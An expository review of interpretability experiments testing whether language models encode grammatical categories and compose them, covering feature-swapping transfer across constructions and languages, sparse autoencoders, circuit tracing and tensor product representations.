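The researchers used DAS to train single directions on Pythia models at every layer and at every position from the filler onwards. They trained some directions on one construction and others on all but one, then tested each direction on the constructions left out of its training. The expected next words vary between constructions, so a direction that only promoted full stops would not transfer to all of them.

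Two controls tested other explanations. The first was subject–verb agreement, as in "The boy that the man liked is", which spans a similar distance but involves no filler. The second contrasted "Last night some man ran" with "Yesterday that boy liked", where the expected next words are again a full stop and "him", respectively. At every position in the single-clause sentences, directions transferred significantly better to constructions outside their training set than to either control. The main results come from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results.

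The second control contrasts an intransitive verb with a transitive one. Fillers and intransitive verbs both allow a full stop after the verb, but a categorial grammar distinguishes them. "The man ran" is a complete S, while "the man liked" is S/NP, which still lacks a noun phrase on its right. The weak transfer therefore fits the grammar, because the direction seems to carry something about the filler and not just the information that no object will follow the verb.

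Transfer between the constructions was uneven, however. It was stronger when the fillers matched in animacy (both like "who" or both like "what"), even within one construction, although standard accounts of fillers and gaps give animacy no role. Transfer was also stronger between similar constructions. Rare constructions such as pseudo-clefts tended to benefit from directions trained on common ones. Relative clauses were an exception, because they are very common but directions trained on them did not help much elsewhere. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to how little relative clauses resemble the rarer constructions.

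Directions trained on one clause also worked less well in sentences with two clauses, such as "I know who the woman said that the man liked". They worked up to the first subject, where the model can't yet tell that a second clause is coming. The effect dropped at the first verb and recovered only towards the last verb. If the model had a single marker for an unfilled gap and kept it unchanged through the sentence, the effect should not have dropped.

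*Filling in the Mechanisms* repeats part of the experiment with a much smaller model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. On the odds measure from CausalGym, directions trained and tested on main questions scored 10.56, and those trained and tested on topicalization scored 9.79. Directions trained on main questions scored 6.21 on topicalization, which is 63 percent of the score for directions trained on topicalization itself. Directions trained on topicalization scored 7.82 on main questions, 74 percent of the score for directions trained on main questions.

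Matching animacy helped here too. But this study had no control like "ran" and "liked", and the paper acknowledges that punctuation may have influenced the results. In both constructions the study used, a filler makes a punctuation mark more likely and an object less likely, so part of the transfer could come from a punctuation cue.

### From one language to another

Languages differ in nearly all their words, so transfer between them is hard to explain by memory for particular words. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* tests fifteen languages in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. A single direction had to carry one of three distinctions:

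- **Number agreement:** "The man near the cabinet is", against "The men near the cabinet are".
- **Pronoun gender:** "James lied because he", against "Mary lied because she".
- **Fillers and gaps:** "I know what she saw", against "I know that she saw".

Not every language suits every test (Chinese verbs, for example, don't agree in number), but seven languages appear in all three. The researchers trained a direction in one language, such as English, and applied it to matched sentences in another, such as Bulgarian.

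For all three distinctions and in all four models, transfer to other languages was significantly above two of the controls, random labels and unrelated constructions. The directions also generally worked when the researchers measured new grammatical next words. A direction that only linked English words to their translations should have failed this check. The researchers could run it for number and fillers but not for gender, where they found no alternative words that worked across languages.

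Transfer was weaker between less similar languages. The researchers measured the typological distance between two languages by comparing lists of their syntactic features. In a regression, greater distance was associated with less transfer for all nine combinations of distinction and sentence position, with coefficients from −0.32 to −1.04. Language families such as Romance and Slavic explained the pattern less well. For fillers and gaps, transfer within a family was no better than transfer across all languages.

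It isn't clear which kind of similarity between languages matters for transfer. Languages with similar syntax also tend to share related words and tokens, and the study had too few languages to separate these factors. Shared tokens can't explain all of the transfer, though, because it stayed above the controls even between languages with different scripts. The amount of training data seemed to matter less than how typical a language was of the group, but these correlations rest on only 7 to 13 languages.

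A direction that transfers can also capture only part of a category. English distinguishes singular from plural, while Arabic also has a dual, used for exactly two things. A direction trained on English pairs might work less well in Arabic for that reason, but a researcher could not tell from the reduced effect that Arabic has a dual. Similarly, a direction trained on "rejected" and "arrived" can represent one contrast between verbs, but not the full set of verb types.

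### What partial transfer says about categories

In a categorial grammar, an expression either has type (S\NP)/NP or doesn't, and a rule that applies to one member of a category applies equally to all of them. The simplest prediction is therefore that an edit to the category will work as well on new words and constructions as on those used to build the edit. None of these studies found such uniform transfer. Transfer was well above the controls but usually incomplete, and it varied with animacy, construction and language.

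Incomplete transfer doesn't rule out a sharp category, because the model may add something specific to each construction. Suppose that it uses one direction for questions and another for topicalization, and that the two have a cosine of 0.8. Let the base and source differ by an amount D along the topicalization direction. A swap along the question direction then does the following:

1. It detects a difference of 0.8D, since the directions only partly overlap.
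2. It moves the activation by 0.8D along the question direction.
3. That moves the activation by 0.8 × 0.8D, or 0.64D, along the topicalization direction.

In general, the fraction that transfers is the square of the cosine. A transfer of 64 percent could therefore come from a component that both constructions share fully, plus a smaller one specific to each. Houghton and colleagues found a similar mixture in nouns and verbs.

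Training on several constructions at once should then help, because the shared component is the same in each while the specific ones partly cancel out. In this example, averaging the directions of six constructions would raise the transfer to a seventh from 64 to about 77 percent, whichever construction came seventh. If the model had only resemblances between particular constructions, with no component common to all of them, transfer would depend on whether the training set included a similar construction. Boguraev and colleagues found signs of both. Directions trained on six constructions generally worked on the seventh, but less well on relative clauses and embedded questions.

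Sometimes weaker transfer is the correct result. *Causal Drawbridges* takes a direction trained on ordinary questions like "I saw what she got" and tests it on questions with two joined verbs. English speakers readily accept "I know what she looked down and saw", but not "I know what she hates art and loves", and they rate many other sentences in between. The preferences of 25 models correlated with the human ratings at between 0.54 and 0.80. The researchers then edited three of the models, and the direction had more effect on the sentences that those models accepted more readily. An edit that worked equally well on every sentence would have matched English speakers' judgments less closely.

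Boguraev and colleagues add that linguists haven't settled how regular a behaviour must be to count as following a rule, in people or in models. A test of whether a category governs composition therefore shouldn't require identical effects on every word, but the effect should exceed the controls for every word in the category, including words unlike those in the training set. If verbs unlike any of the training verbs showed no more effect than the controls, stored examples would explain the result better than a category would.

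Measuring only the size of an edit's effect on the log-odds can also hide whether the model's behaviour has changed sharply. If an edit built from other verbs moves the comma score after "rejected" from −4 to +1 and the score after "dismissed" from −4 to +2, the effects differ in size, but both verbs now behave as intransitives. If the edit instead moved both scores from −4 to −1, the effects would be equal, but the model would still predict an object after each verb.

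## Tracing the path from category to combination

A successful swap shows that a direction at some position carries a category, but not how the model gets from there to the next word. In "After the politician rejected the bill", the model has to determine that "rejected" needs an object, identify "the bill" as a noun phrase, and combine the two before it predicts a comma. A circuit is the part of a model's computation that suffices for a given behaviour. Tracing one means finding where each of these steps happens and what information passes between them.

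A traced circuit allows tests that a single edit does not. If one attention head carries the verb's category to "bill", switching off that head should remove the verb's influence on whether the model predicts a comma after "bill", but should not change the prediction directly after "rejected".

### Describing an activation as a few features

Tracing needs parts that each do one job, and single neurons seldom do. Hanna and Mueller cite a neuron that responded to sentences about the meaning of songs, objects in containers and historical dates. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation x as a list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

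f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e), and then x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The autoencoder learns the matrices W and the offsets b. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus an offset. Training adjusts W and b to bring x̂ close to x while keeping most features at 0, either by penalising large activations or by keeping only the k largest.

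In an invented example, the activation at "rejected" is (1.2, 1.6), and three features have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activation equals both 1.2A + 1.6B and 2C, and the pressure to use few features favours 2C. If C is also active on "dismissed" but not on "arrived", a researcher might label it "needs an object". To test the label, the researcher clamps the feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value such as 0, rebuilding the vector and running the later layers on it.

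### Features that track a category and do nothing

A feature can fit its label almost perfectly and still fail this test. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, worked with a grammar they had written themselves, so they knew exactly which categories it contained. It has six parts of speech, with ten words each, and three rules:

- A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
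- A noun phrase is a pronoun, a noun, an adjective with a noun, or two noun phrases joined by a conjunction.
- A verb phrase is a verb with or without a noun phrase after it, a verb phrase with an adverb, or two verb phrases joined by a conjunction.

They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from this grammar until more than 99 percent of what it generated was grammatical, then trained autoencoders on the output of its first layer. Some of the resulting features closely matched parts of speech. The correlation between a feature's activation and its category was 0.932 for conjunctions, 0.964 for verbs, 0.985 for adjectives and 0.999 for adverbs.

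The team then clamped the adjective feature at every word while the model generated sentences, trying 11 values up to the largest they had observed, in both the positive and negative directions. In this grammar only a noun can follow an adjective, so one end of the range should have filled the sentences with nouns. The proportions of the six parts of speech and the share of grammatical sentences hardly changed. Clamping features for other parts of speech had no visible effect either.

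Another of Menon and colleagues' languages comes closer to the types of categorial grammar. It consists of arithmetic expressions in which the operator comes first and takes one, two or three inputs. One feature was active almost exactly when a single expression was still missing, much as S/NP marks a sentence that lacks one noun phrase. Menon and colleagues clamped this feature to different values while the model completed four sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The model supplied the right number each time, whatever the value.

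The model may have been using the same information from elsewhere. The autoencoder that produced the part-of-speech features allowed 128 features to be active at once, as many as the activation has dimensions, so clamping one feature could leave the category encoded in several others.

Menon and colleagues then added a causal term to the autoencoder's training. For each word, they found the word in the same sentence with the most similar features and mixed the two sets of features in a random proportion. They penalized the autoencoder more the further the model's output was from the same mixture of the two original outputs. This time features emerged for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and the team predicted the features' effects from the grammar.

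| Feature clamped to a high value | What the grammar allows next | Predicted effect on the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | A noun | More nouns |
| Verb | Anything except a verb | Fewer verbs |
| Adverb | A conjunction, another adverb or the end | More conjunctions and adverbs |

All three predictions held. The added term changes only the autoencoder's training, not the language model's, so the earlier null results probably reflect which features the autoencoder had learned. They don't show that the language model doesn't use parts of speech.

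Once the clamps shifted the proportions noticeably, though, the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply. Menon and colleagues connect this with the difficulty of separating properties that occur together in the data. But clamping would also produce ungrammatical sentences if the category does govern how the model combines words. A model that treats every word as an adjective should put a noun after every word, including after other nouns. Clamping the feature at a single word would help separate this effect from damage caused by the clamp.

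The new features also acted through a very short path. When the team passed on only the change that a clamped adjective feature caused in the next layer's attention, the predictions stayed almost the same. Passing on only the change in that layer's MLP, which processes each position by itself, reproduced nearly the whole effect. This fits the finding that adjectives, verbs and adverbs got causal features, because what can follow each of them is fixed in this grammar. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, which the model needs attention to determine. The causal term favours features with a simple, nearly linear effect on the output, so it found categories with a fixed set of possible next words and missed those where the set depends on the rest of the sentence.

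### Attribution and ablation

The autoencoders that Hanna and Mueller used for Pythia-70m have 32,768 features each. To find the ones that matter for a given prediction, they followed these steps:

1. Choose a score for the behaviour, such as the probability of a comma minus the probability of "was".
2. Run the model on the test sentences and record how active each feature is at each word.
3. Estimate how much the score would change if a feature dropped to 0. This estimate is the feature's attribution.
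4. Keep the features with large attributions, and connect two of them where the later one depends strongly on the earlier one.
5. Ablate the remaining features, here by setting them to 0, and check whether the behaviour survives.

Step 3 uses an estimate because removing each feature would take a separate run of the model. The simplest estimate multiplies the feature's activation by the rate at which the score changes with that activation.

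Multiplying a feature's activation by the slope at that activation can give a very poor estimate of the effect of removing the feature. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 might raise the score by 1 as it goes from 0 to 1 and have no further effect above that. Removing it would lower the score by 1, but the slope at 4 is 0, so the estimate is also 0. Hanna and Mueller therefore average the slope over values between 0 and the actual activation. At 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6, the slope is 1 three times and 0 seven times. The average is 0.3, so the estimate becomes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is close to the true effect of 1.

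Step 5 produces a number called faithfulness:

F = (circuit alone − nothing) / (full model − nothing).

Each term is the model's preference for one continuation over the other, and "nothing" means that all the features are set to 0. If the preference is 0.5 for nothing and 2.5 for the full model, a circuit that produces a preference of 2.5 has a faithfulness of 1. A circuit that produces 0.9 has a faithfulness of 0.2, and one that produces 7.46 has a faithfulness of 3.48.

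### Grammatical roles beside the word "the"

Hanna and Mueller traced two kinds of garden-path sentence. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" can be the object of "signed" or the subject of the next clause. In "The guitarist knew the song", "the song" can be the object of "knew" or the subject of a clause such as "the song was too long".

| Model | Sentences like "signed the bill": features | Faithfulness | Sentences like "knew the song": features | Faithfulness |
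|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 65 | 3.48 | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 182 | 0.23 | 179 | 0.07 |

None of these circuits reproduces the model's behaviour. The 155 features recover only a fifth of Pythia's preference. The 65 features produce a preference more than three times as strong as the model's, probably because the circuit leaves out many features that support the garden-path reading and would have weakened that preference. Faithfulness approaches 1 only with many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, too many to label by hand. So the circuits identify some influential features but could easily miss a category that matters for these sentences.

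Most features in Pythia's early layers each detect a single word. One is active only on "the", which should not affect whether the next noun is a subject or an object, yet it influences the prediction. Later layers contain features for subjects, for objects and nouns after prepositions, and for places where a subordinate clause could end. Features for both readings of the noun are usually active at once, so the model represents both possibilities. Some influential features have no clear meaning.

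To test the grammatical features, Hanna and Mueller tried to reverse Pythia's preferred reading. In sentences with phrases like "signed the bill", they turned subject features on and object features off at the last noun, and moved the end-of-clause signal from the noun back to the verb. The model then preferred "was" to a comma. The opposite changes made it prefer a full stop after "knew the song". Clamping equal numbers of random features had no effect. The same edits worked on nearly 16,000 more sentences, although the features came from only 24 sentences of each kind.

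The reversal was less clean in Gemma. After the edit to sentences like "knew the song", the full stop was more probable than "was", but its probability rose only to 0.4 percent. Most of the probability presumably went to words that fit neither reading.

These edits show that grammatical roles affect the next word. They are weaker evidence about the verb's category, because they set the noun's role directly and bypass the step in which "rejected" would make "the bill" its object. The circuit for "knew the song" does include features for verbs that take a clause, which are closer to a category. But Hanna and Mueller switched these off at the verb at the same time as they changed the noun's features, so the result doesn't isolate the verb features' contribution. The edits also cover only sentences with the noun phrase present, which is half of the two-by-two prediction. The circuit diagrams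 connect features with arrows, but the researchers did not test what those connections do.

The features mattered much less when Hanna and Mueller changed the task. They gave Gemma whole sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked whether the boy fed the chicken. The correct answer is no, because the sentence is short for "The boy who was fed the chicken smiled". Gemma correctly answered 83 percent of such questions for sentences like "knew the song" and 71 percent for sentences like "signed the bill".

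The circuits for answering questions shared almost no features with the circuits for predicting the next word (none for one kind of sentence and 0.2 percent for the other). Turning the subject and object features up or down barely changed the answers. The features that influenced the answers were ones that promote "Yes" or "No", including some that are active on phrases like "Certainly". A grammatical feature can therefore influence the next word without determining the model's later answers about the sentence.

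### Carrying a variable's type through a program

In an ordinary model, an arrow between two features summarises the effect of many weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided this by training models at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are 0. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and researchers can follow each one.

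The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part stayed frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged task performance.

One task depends on the type of a variable. A program begins with either "current = set()", which creates an empty set, or "current = """, which creates an empty piece of text, called a string. When "current" appears again, the model has to choose between ".add", which works for sets, and "+=", which works for strings. From inspecting the circuit, Gao and colleagues believe that it takes two attention steps:

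1. In layer 4, an attention head copies the name "current" to the position of "set()" or the empty string.
2. When "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that earlier position. It copies information from there to the current position, where the model chooses ".add" or "+=".

A swap alone can't give this kind of account, in which the variable's name determines where to look, the assigned value supplies the information, and the two come together at the later mention of the variable. The account involves seven attention channels (the individual numbers that attention heads read and write) and their 100 connections to the rest of the network.

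It's less clear that this path carries a type. The programs create each type in only one way, so the layer 6 head might just copy the fact that the earlier token was "set()". The circuit that the same team traced for closing quotation marks is more abstract, because an early MLP computes one signal for any opening quote and another for whether it is single or double. The team describes no comparable step in the variable circuit that groups different expressions together.

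Swapping in values from a set written differently would help to show whether the circuit carries a general type. Python also creates sets with expressions such as "{1, 2}". If the unedited model chooses ".add" after "current = {1, 2}", a researcher could copy the values that the layer 6 head reads there into a program that begins with an empty string. If the circuit carries a general type, the swap should make ".add" and ".remove", which sets allow, more likely and ".upper", which strings allow, less likely. If only ".add" became more likely, the circuit would look more like a link to one particular continuation. The swap should also not affect the continuations of a second variable in the program.

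Such a result would go further than the steering of code types described earlier, where one vector restored whichever type label was correct. But Gao and colleagues found their circuit in a version of the task where the variable is always called "current". A general mechanism has to connect any name with its type, so testing for one requires new names.

Variable names also reveal a weakness of swapping between matched inputs. In another version of the task, both programs in a pair use the same name, but the name differs from pair to pair. Gao and colleagues point out that a swap within a pair therefore can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. Freezing parts at their average does detect it. The same problem would arise with "After the politician rejected the bill" and "After the politician arrived the bill". Swapping between them could reveal where the model uses the verb's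 category, but not how it recognises "the bill" as a noun phrase, because both contain it.

An accurate circuit should also predict the model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and that a stray bracket in a comment would inflate it. Both changes caused errors in the model, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The variable circuit could be tested in a similar way. If a program first assigns a set to "current" and later assigns it a string, neither of the two steps described would favour the more recent value, so the model might wrongly choose ".add".

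Weights can also do other jobs outside the task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set individual weights to 0, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. They then tested the rules on new text. The rules were reliable for 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled from the sparse OpenAI model, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes, and most of the sparse model's weights lack even this partial explanation.

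Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. The researchers have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated that change into an ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other kind of quote. They did not report the same experiment for variable types.

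### Swapping the operation and its input

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The method, introduced in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, starts by building a more readable replacement for the model. A network called a cross-layer transcoder imitates the MLPs using 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. It reproduces the computation the MLPs perform, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs an activation.

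For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the replacement model gets wrong, and they keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. The influence of one feature on another is then a sum, and they draw these influences as an attribution graph. The graph describes the replacement model, so they test its predictions by changing the corresponding features in Claude itself.

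In one example, Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs suggested that Claude handles three things separately: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer. The researchers replaced each in turn.

| What they replaced | Where | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" features with "synonym" features | Last position, middle layers | A synonym of "small" |
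| "Small" features with "hot" features | The word "small", early layers | The opposite of "hot" |
| Features for one language with those for another | Last position, first few layers | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese, and the answers stayed in the right language. The parts are therefore separable to a considerable degree. However, the synonym features had to be unnaturally active. The answer changed only when they were about four times as active as in the prompt they came from, and the researchers set them to six times that level.

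Composition requires separable parts, but finding them doesn't show that categories restrict which parts can combine. "Small" and "hot" are both adjectives with obvious opposites, so replacing one with the other is like swapping "think" for "believe". The words are also in quotation marks, and any quoted word can grammatically follow "the opposite of".

A better test would use operations that accept different categories, such as "the past tense of", which needs a verb, and "the plural of", which needs a noun. Replacing "arrive" with "table" should make the plural easier to find and the past tense harder. The decisive experiment would then edit only the noun or verb features of a word like "walk", which has both a plural and a past tense, and check whether the model gets better at one operation and worse at the other.

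Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues may reflect a restriction, though one based on meaning. Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Replacements that were not US states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention. The researchers suggest that those features may fit less naturally into the circuit. Frequency or the strength of the features could also explain the difference, so establishing a restriction would require matched examples.

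Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even the successful antonym graph doesn't explain the most important step. The "opposite" features turn "small" into "large" partly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, but the method treats attention patterns as fixed.

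### Why attention connects two words

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. An attention head decides how much one position should draw on another by computing a score from both activations. If each activation is a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ (activation of feature i × activation of feature j × weight for the pair i, j) + remaining terms.

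Feature i is at the position that receives information, and feature j is at a position that might supply it. If "opposite" has an activation of 2, "adjective" has an activation of 3 and the weight for the pair is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Turning off either feature removes that contribution. These contributions are the most informative part of the circuit for a question about composition, because they show which property of one expression makes the model connect it with another.

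In the French version of the antonym prompt, Kamath and colleagues found a limited set of attention heads that link "small" to "large". When they suppressed the "opposite" features at the position these heads attend from, Claude became much less likely to answer "large" and began to give synonyms of "small". Suppressing "adjective" features at the position the heads attend to had a similar but weaker effect, so a grammatical category seems to help the heads find the word to operate on. But the experiment only weakened the category. To test whether the category determines which word the operation applies to, one could add "adjective" features to a noun elsewhere in the prompt and check whether the heads attend to that noun instead.

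The pair scores also only partly explain where a head attends, because its attention is divided among positions. A word can receive more attention because its own score is high or because the other words' scores are low, and the researchers still have to look for the second cause by hand. Heads can also substitute for one another. In a different example, Kamath and colleagues had to edit between 3 and 10 percent of all heads to change the model's behaviour, apparently because later heads took over when earlier ones stopped attending.

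*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, a newer method that looks in small subspaces of two words' activations for the signals that cause attention between them. It needs only one run of the original model, with no replacement model and no swaps. Each circuit it finds is specific to one prompt, but a category has to work across many. To use the method on transitivity, a researcher could trace "rejected the bill" and "dismissed the claim" separately, check whether the same signal connects verb and object in both, then swap that signal into a sentence with "arrived".

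## Testing the composed meaning as well as the next word

Most of the experiments so far measure an edit by its effect on the model's next word, such as the comma after "rejected". But a category could help a model predict that word without affecting what the model takes the sentence to mean. "The doctor helped the lawyer" and "The lawyer helped the doctor" contain the same categories in the same order, and a full stop is about equally likely after both. A model that tracked only categories could therefore predict the full stop without recording who helped whom. In practice, the features that changed Gemma's next word in garden-path sentences barely changed its answers to questions about those sentences.

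### Ways to read out a meaning

Suppose a researcher leaves the text "The clever doctor helped the lawyer" as it is, but edits the activations so that "clever" describes the lawyer. The table shows four ways to check whether the edit has changed the meaning.

| Readout | What the researcher asks | Before the edit | After a successful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Does it follow that someone clever helped the lawyer? | Yes | No |
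| Paraphrase | Is this closer to "The doctor, who was clever, helped the lawyer" or "The doctor helped the lawyer, who was clever"? | The version with the clever doctor | The version with the clever lawyer |
| Transformation | Make the sentence passive | "The lawyer was helped by the clever doctor" | "The clever lawyer was helped by the doctor" |
| Comprehension | Who was clever? | The doctor | The lawyer |

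Each readout has a weakness. An edit that makes "No" more likely after any question would pass the inference test. In a paraphrase test, the model can pick the sentence that shares more words with the original. A transformation is harder to get right by luck because the model has to produce a whole sentence, but the task may only require rearranging words. People can turn "The blick daxed the wug" into a passive without knowing what it means. A model might answer the comprehension question from a general association between doctors and cleverness.

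Inference tests also reveal differences in meaning that categories don't capture. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) uses adjective-noun pairs such as "new record" and "alleged thief". Someone who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. All these phrases join an adjective to a noun and fit the same positions in a sentence, so a test of grammatical combination would not distinguish them.

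Swapping words of the same category can test meaning while holding the grammar fixed. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) used sentences like "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful". If "available" replaces "successful", "he" refers to George instead of Paul. They hid the pronoun from ALBERT, a relative of BERT, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two names in its place.

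The largest ALBERT chose the right name in both versions for only 31.5 percent of 200 pairs, compared with 94.1 percent for people. Where it succeeded, replacing the activation at "successful" with the one at "available" in an early layer reversed its choice. Swapping synonyms such as "accessible" and "available" had no significant effect, so changing the word alone was not enough to reverse the choice. The experiment shows that the model combines the adjective's meaning with the rest of the sentence, but not that it uses the category "adjective" to do so.

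### Computing part of an inference

Inference tasks can also show whether a model computes a sentence's meaning in steps. Geiger and colleagues tested this in the 2021 paper that also introduced the adding network. They trained networks to classify pairs of sentences, such as "Every baker eats no bread" and "No angry baker eats no bread", by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

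A program produced the correct answers by comparing the two sentences phrase by phrase. It starts with the relation between the nouns, combines that with the relation between the adjectives, and continues up a tree to the whole sentences. The training set contained just enough examples for a simple symbolic program to infer the rest. A BERT-based network got 88.5 percent of the test examples right, while an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, got 46.3 percent. Without BERT's earlier training on ordinary text, the BERT-based network got only about 49 percent.

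Geiger and colleagues then used interchange interventions to look for the intermediate relations. A simplified example shows what the program predicts:

1. In the base, "some happy baker" contradicts "no baker". The noun phrases are "happy baker" and "baker", and every happy baker is a baker.
2. In the source, the noun phrases are "happy person" and "happy baker", so the relation runs the other way.
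3. Copying only this relation into the base should change the answer from "contradiction" to "neither". The result should match the answer for "some happy person" and "no happy baker". If there is a happy person, there may or may not be a happy baker, so the first statement leaves the second open.

They tested 13 intermediate relations separately, trying dozens of places in BERT for each. They searched 1,000 examples that BERT had answered correctly for the largest group in which a swap between any two members, in either direction, gave the program's answer. At least one swap in the group also had to change the answer.

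The best result was for the relation between the object noun phrases, such as "angry baker" and "baker". It held for a group containing 38.3 percent of the examples, with the swap in BERT's fourth layer at the position of the first sentence's object adjective. The relation between negations reached 21.4 percent, and the other eleven relations ranged from 5.5 to 14.1 percent. In the LSTM, no relation exceeded 2.5 percent.

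BERT therefore seems to compute parts of the rule for some sentences. But the criterion is lenient, because a large group can consist mostly of pairs for which the program predicts no change. Geiger and colleagues also tested each relation alone, so the results don't show that BERT passes one relation to the next step in the tree. The extent of the noun phrase is also uncertain, because the group shrank only slightly, to 37.2 percent, when they added the first sentence's subject noun to the combination.

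The difference between subjects and objects is harder to reconcile with a general category. An adjective and a noun combine in the same way before and after the verb, yet the relation between subject noun phrases held for only 6.7 percent of the examples. BERT might compute this relation somewhere the search did not cover, or across several places. If neither is true, BERT has learned something about objects that it does not apply to noun phrases in general.

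### Binding words to roles

Geiger and colleagues looked for the result of combining two phrases. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (August 2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues ask how an activation can record a combination at all. Adding the vectors for "doctor", "helped" and "lawyer" gives the same total regardless of who helped whom. McCoy and colleagues test a solution that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, the tensor product representation. It gives each word a vector, called a filler, and each position in the structure another vector, called a role. For each word, it multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role to make a table, then adds the tables together.

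In an invented example, let "doctor" be (1, 2), "lawyer" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1).

| What the table encodes | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| doctor ⊗ subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| lawyer ⊗ object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: the doctor helped the lawyer | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Sum with the nouns exchanged | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The roles make the sums for the two sentences differ, whereas without roles both would be (4, 3). Multiplying each row by the subject role and dividing by 2 gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2. This recovers (1, 2), the vector for the subject, "doctor".

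A real activation need not look like such a table, so McCoy and colleagues allow a linear transformation of the sum:

activation ≈ W(Σ filler ⊗ role) + b.

Their method, DISCOVER, learns the fillers, the roles, W and b by making this formula match a network's activations as closely as possible. The researchers supply the list of roles. They then replace the real activations with the formula's output and check whether the network, or a separate decoder, still gives the right answer.

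### Approximating seven language models

McCoy and colleagues applied DISCOVER to seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and the much older GPT-2-XL. They chose the activation at the full stop, the earliest position from which a model can draw on the whole sentence. To find out what this activation contained, they trained new decoders to reconstruct the sentence from it.

For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were always right, both with the real activations and with approximations built from subject, verb and object roles. With more varied sentences, roles based on a word's distance from each end of the sentence worked better than syntactic roles, even when the decoders had to produce a grammatical tree. So at the full stop, the models seem to record mainly word order.

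The decoder sometimes did better with the approximations than with the real activations. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, it reconstructed 71 percent of varied sentences from the real activations and 96 percent from the approximations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the formula imperfectly and that the approximation removes the noise.

Like a probe, a new decoder can extract information that the language model never uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The model performed six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and turning English sentences into passives, questions or the present tense. They replaced the activations at every layer and position in the part of the prompt that changed, and let GPT-OSS produce the answer itself.

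The best approximations assumed that each position holds information about its own word and all earlier ones, with roles suited to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object". With these approximations, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy on every task.

### Moving "clever" from one noun to another

The formula also predicts how to change one part of a sentence. To move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, a researcher subtracts the vector for "clever" as subject adjective and adds the vector for "clever" as object adjective. Later positions carry traces of "clever", so the researcher must edit those too. GPT-OSS should then respond as it does to "The doctor helped the clever lawyer".

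McCoy and colleagues moved modifiers the opposite way, from object to subject, in the task of changing a sentence to the present tense. GPT-OSS produced the intended sentence 98 percent of the time for adjectives, 96 percent for relative clauses and 89 percent for prepositional phrases. The average was 90 percent across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks, with 100 trials of each.

The relative clauses are especially informative because moving one can change the form of its verb. If "who recommends the painter" moves from a singular noun to a plural one, the verb must become "recommend". GPT-OSS made such changes, so the edit affected how other words combined and didn't just move a string of words.

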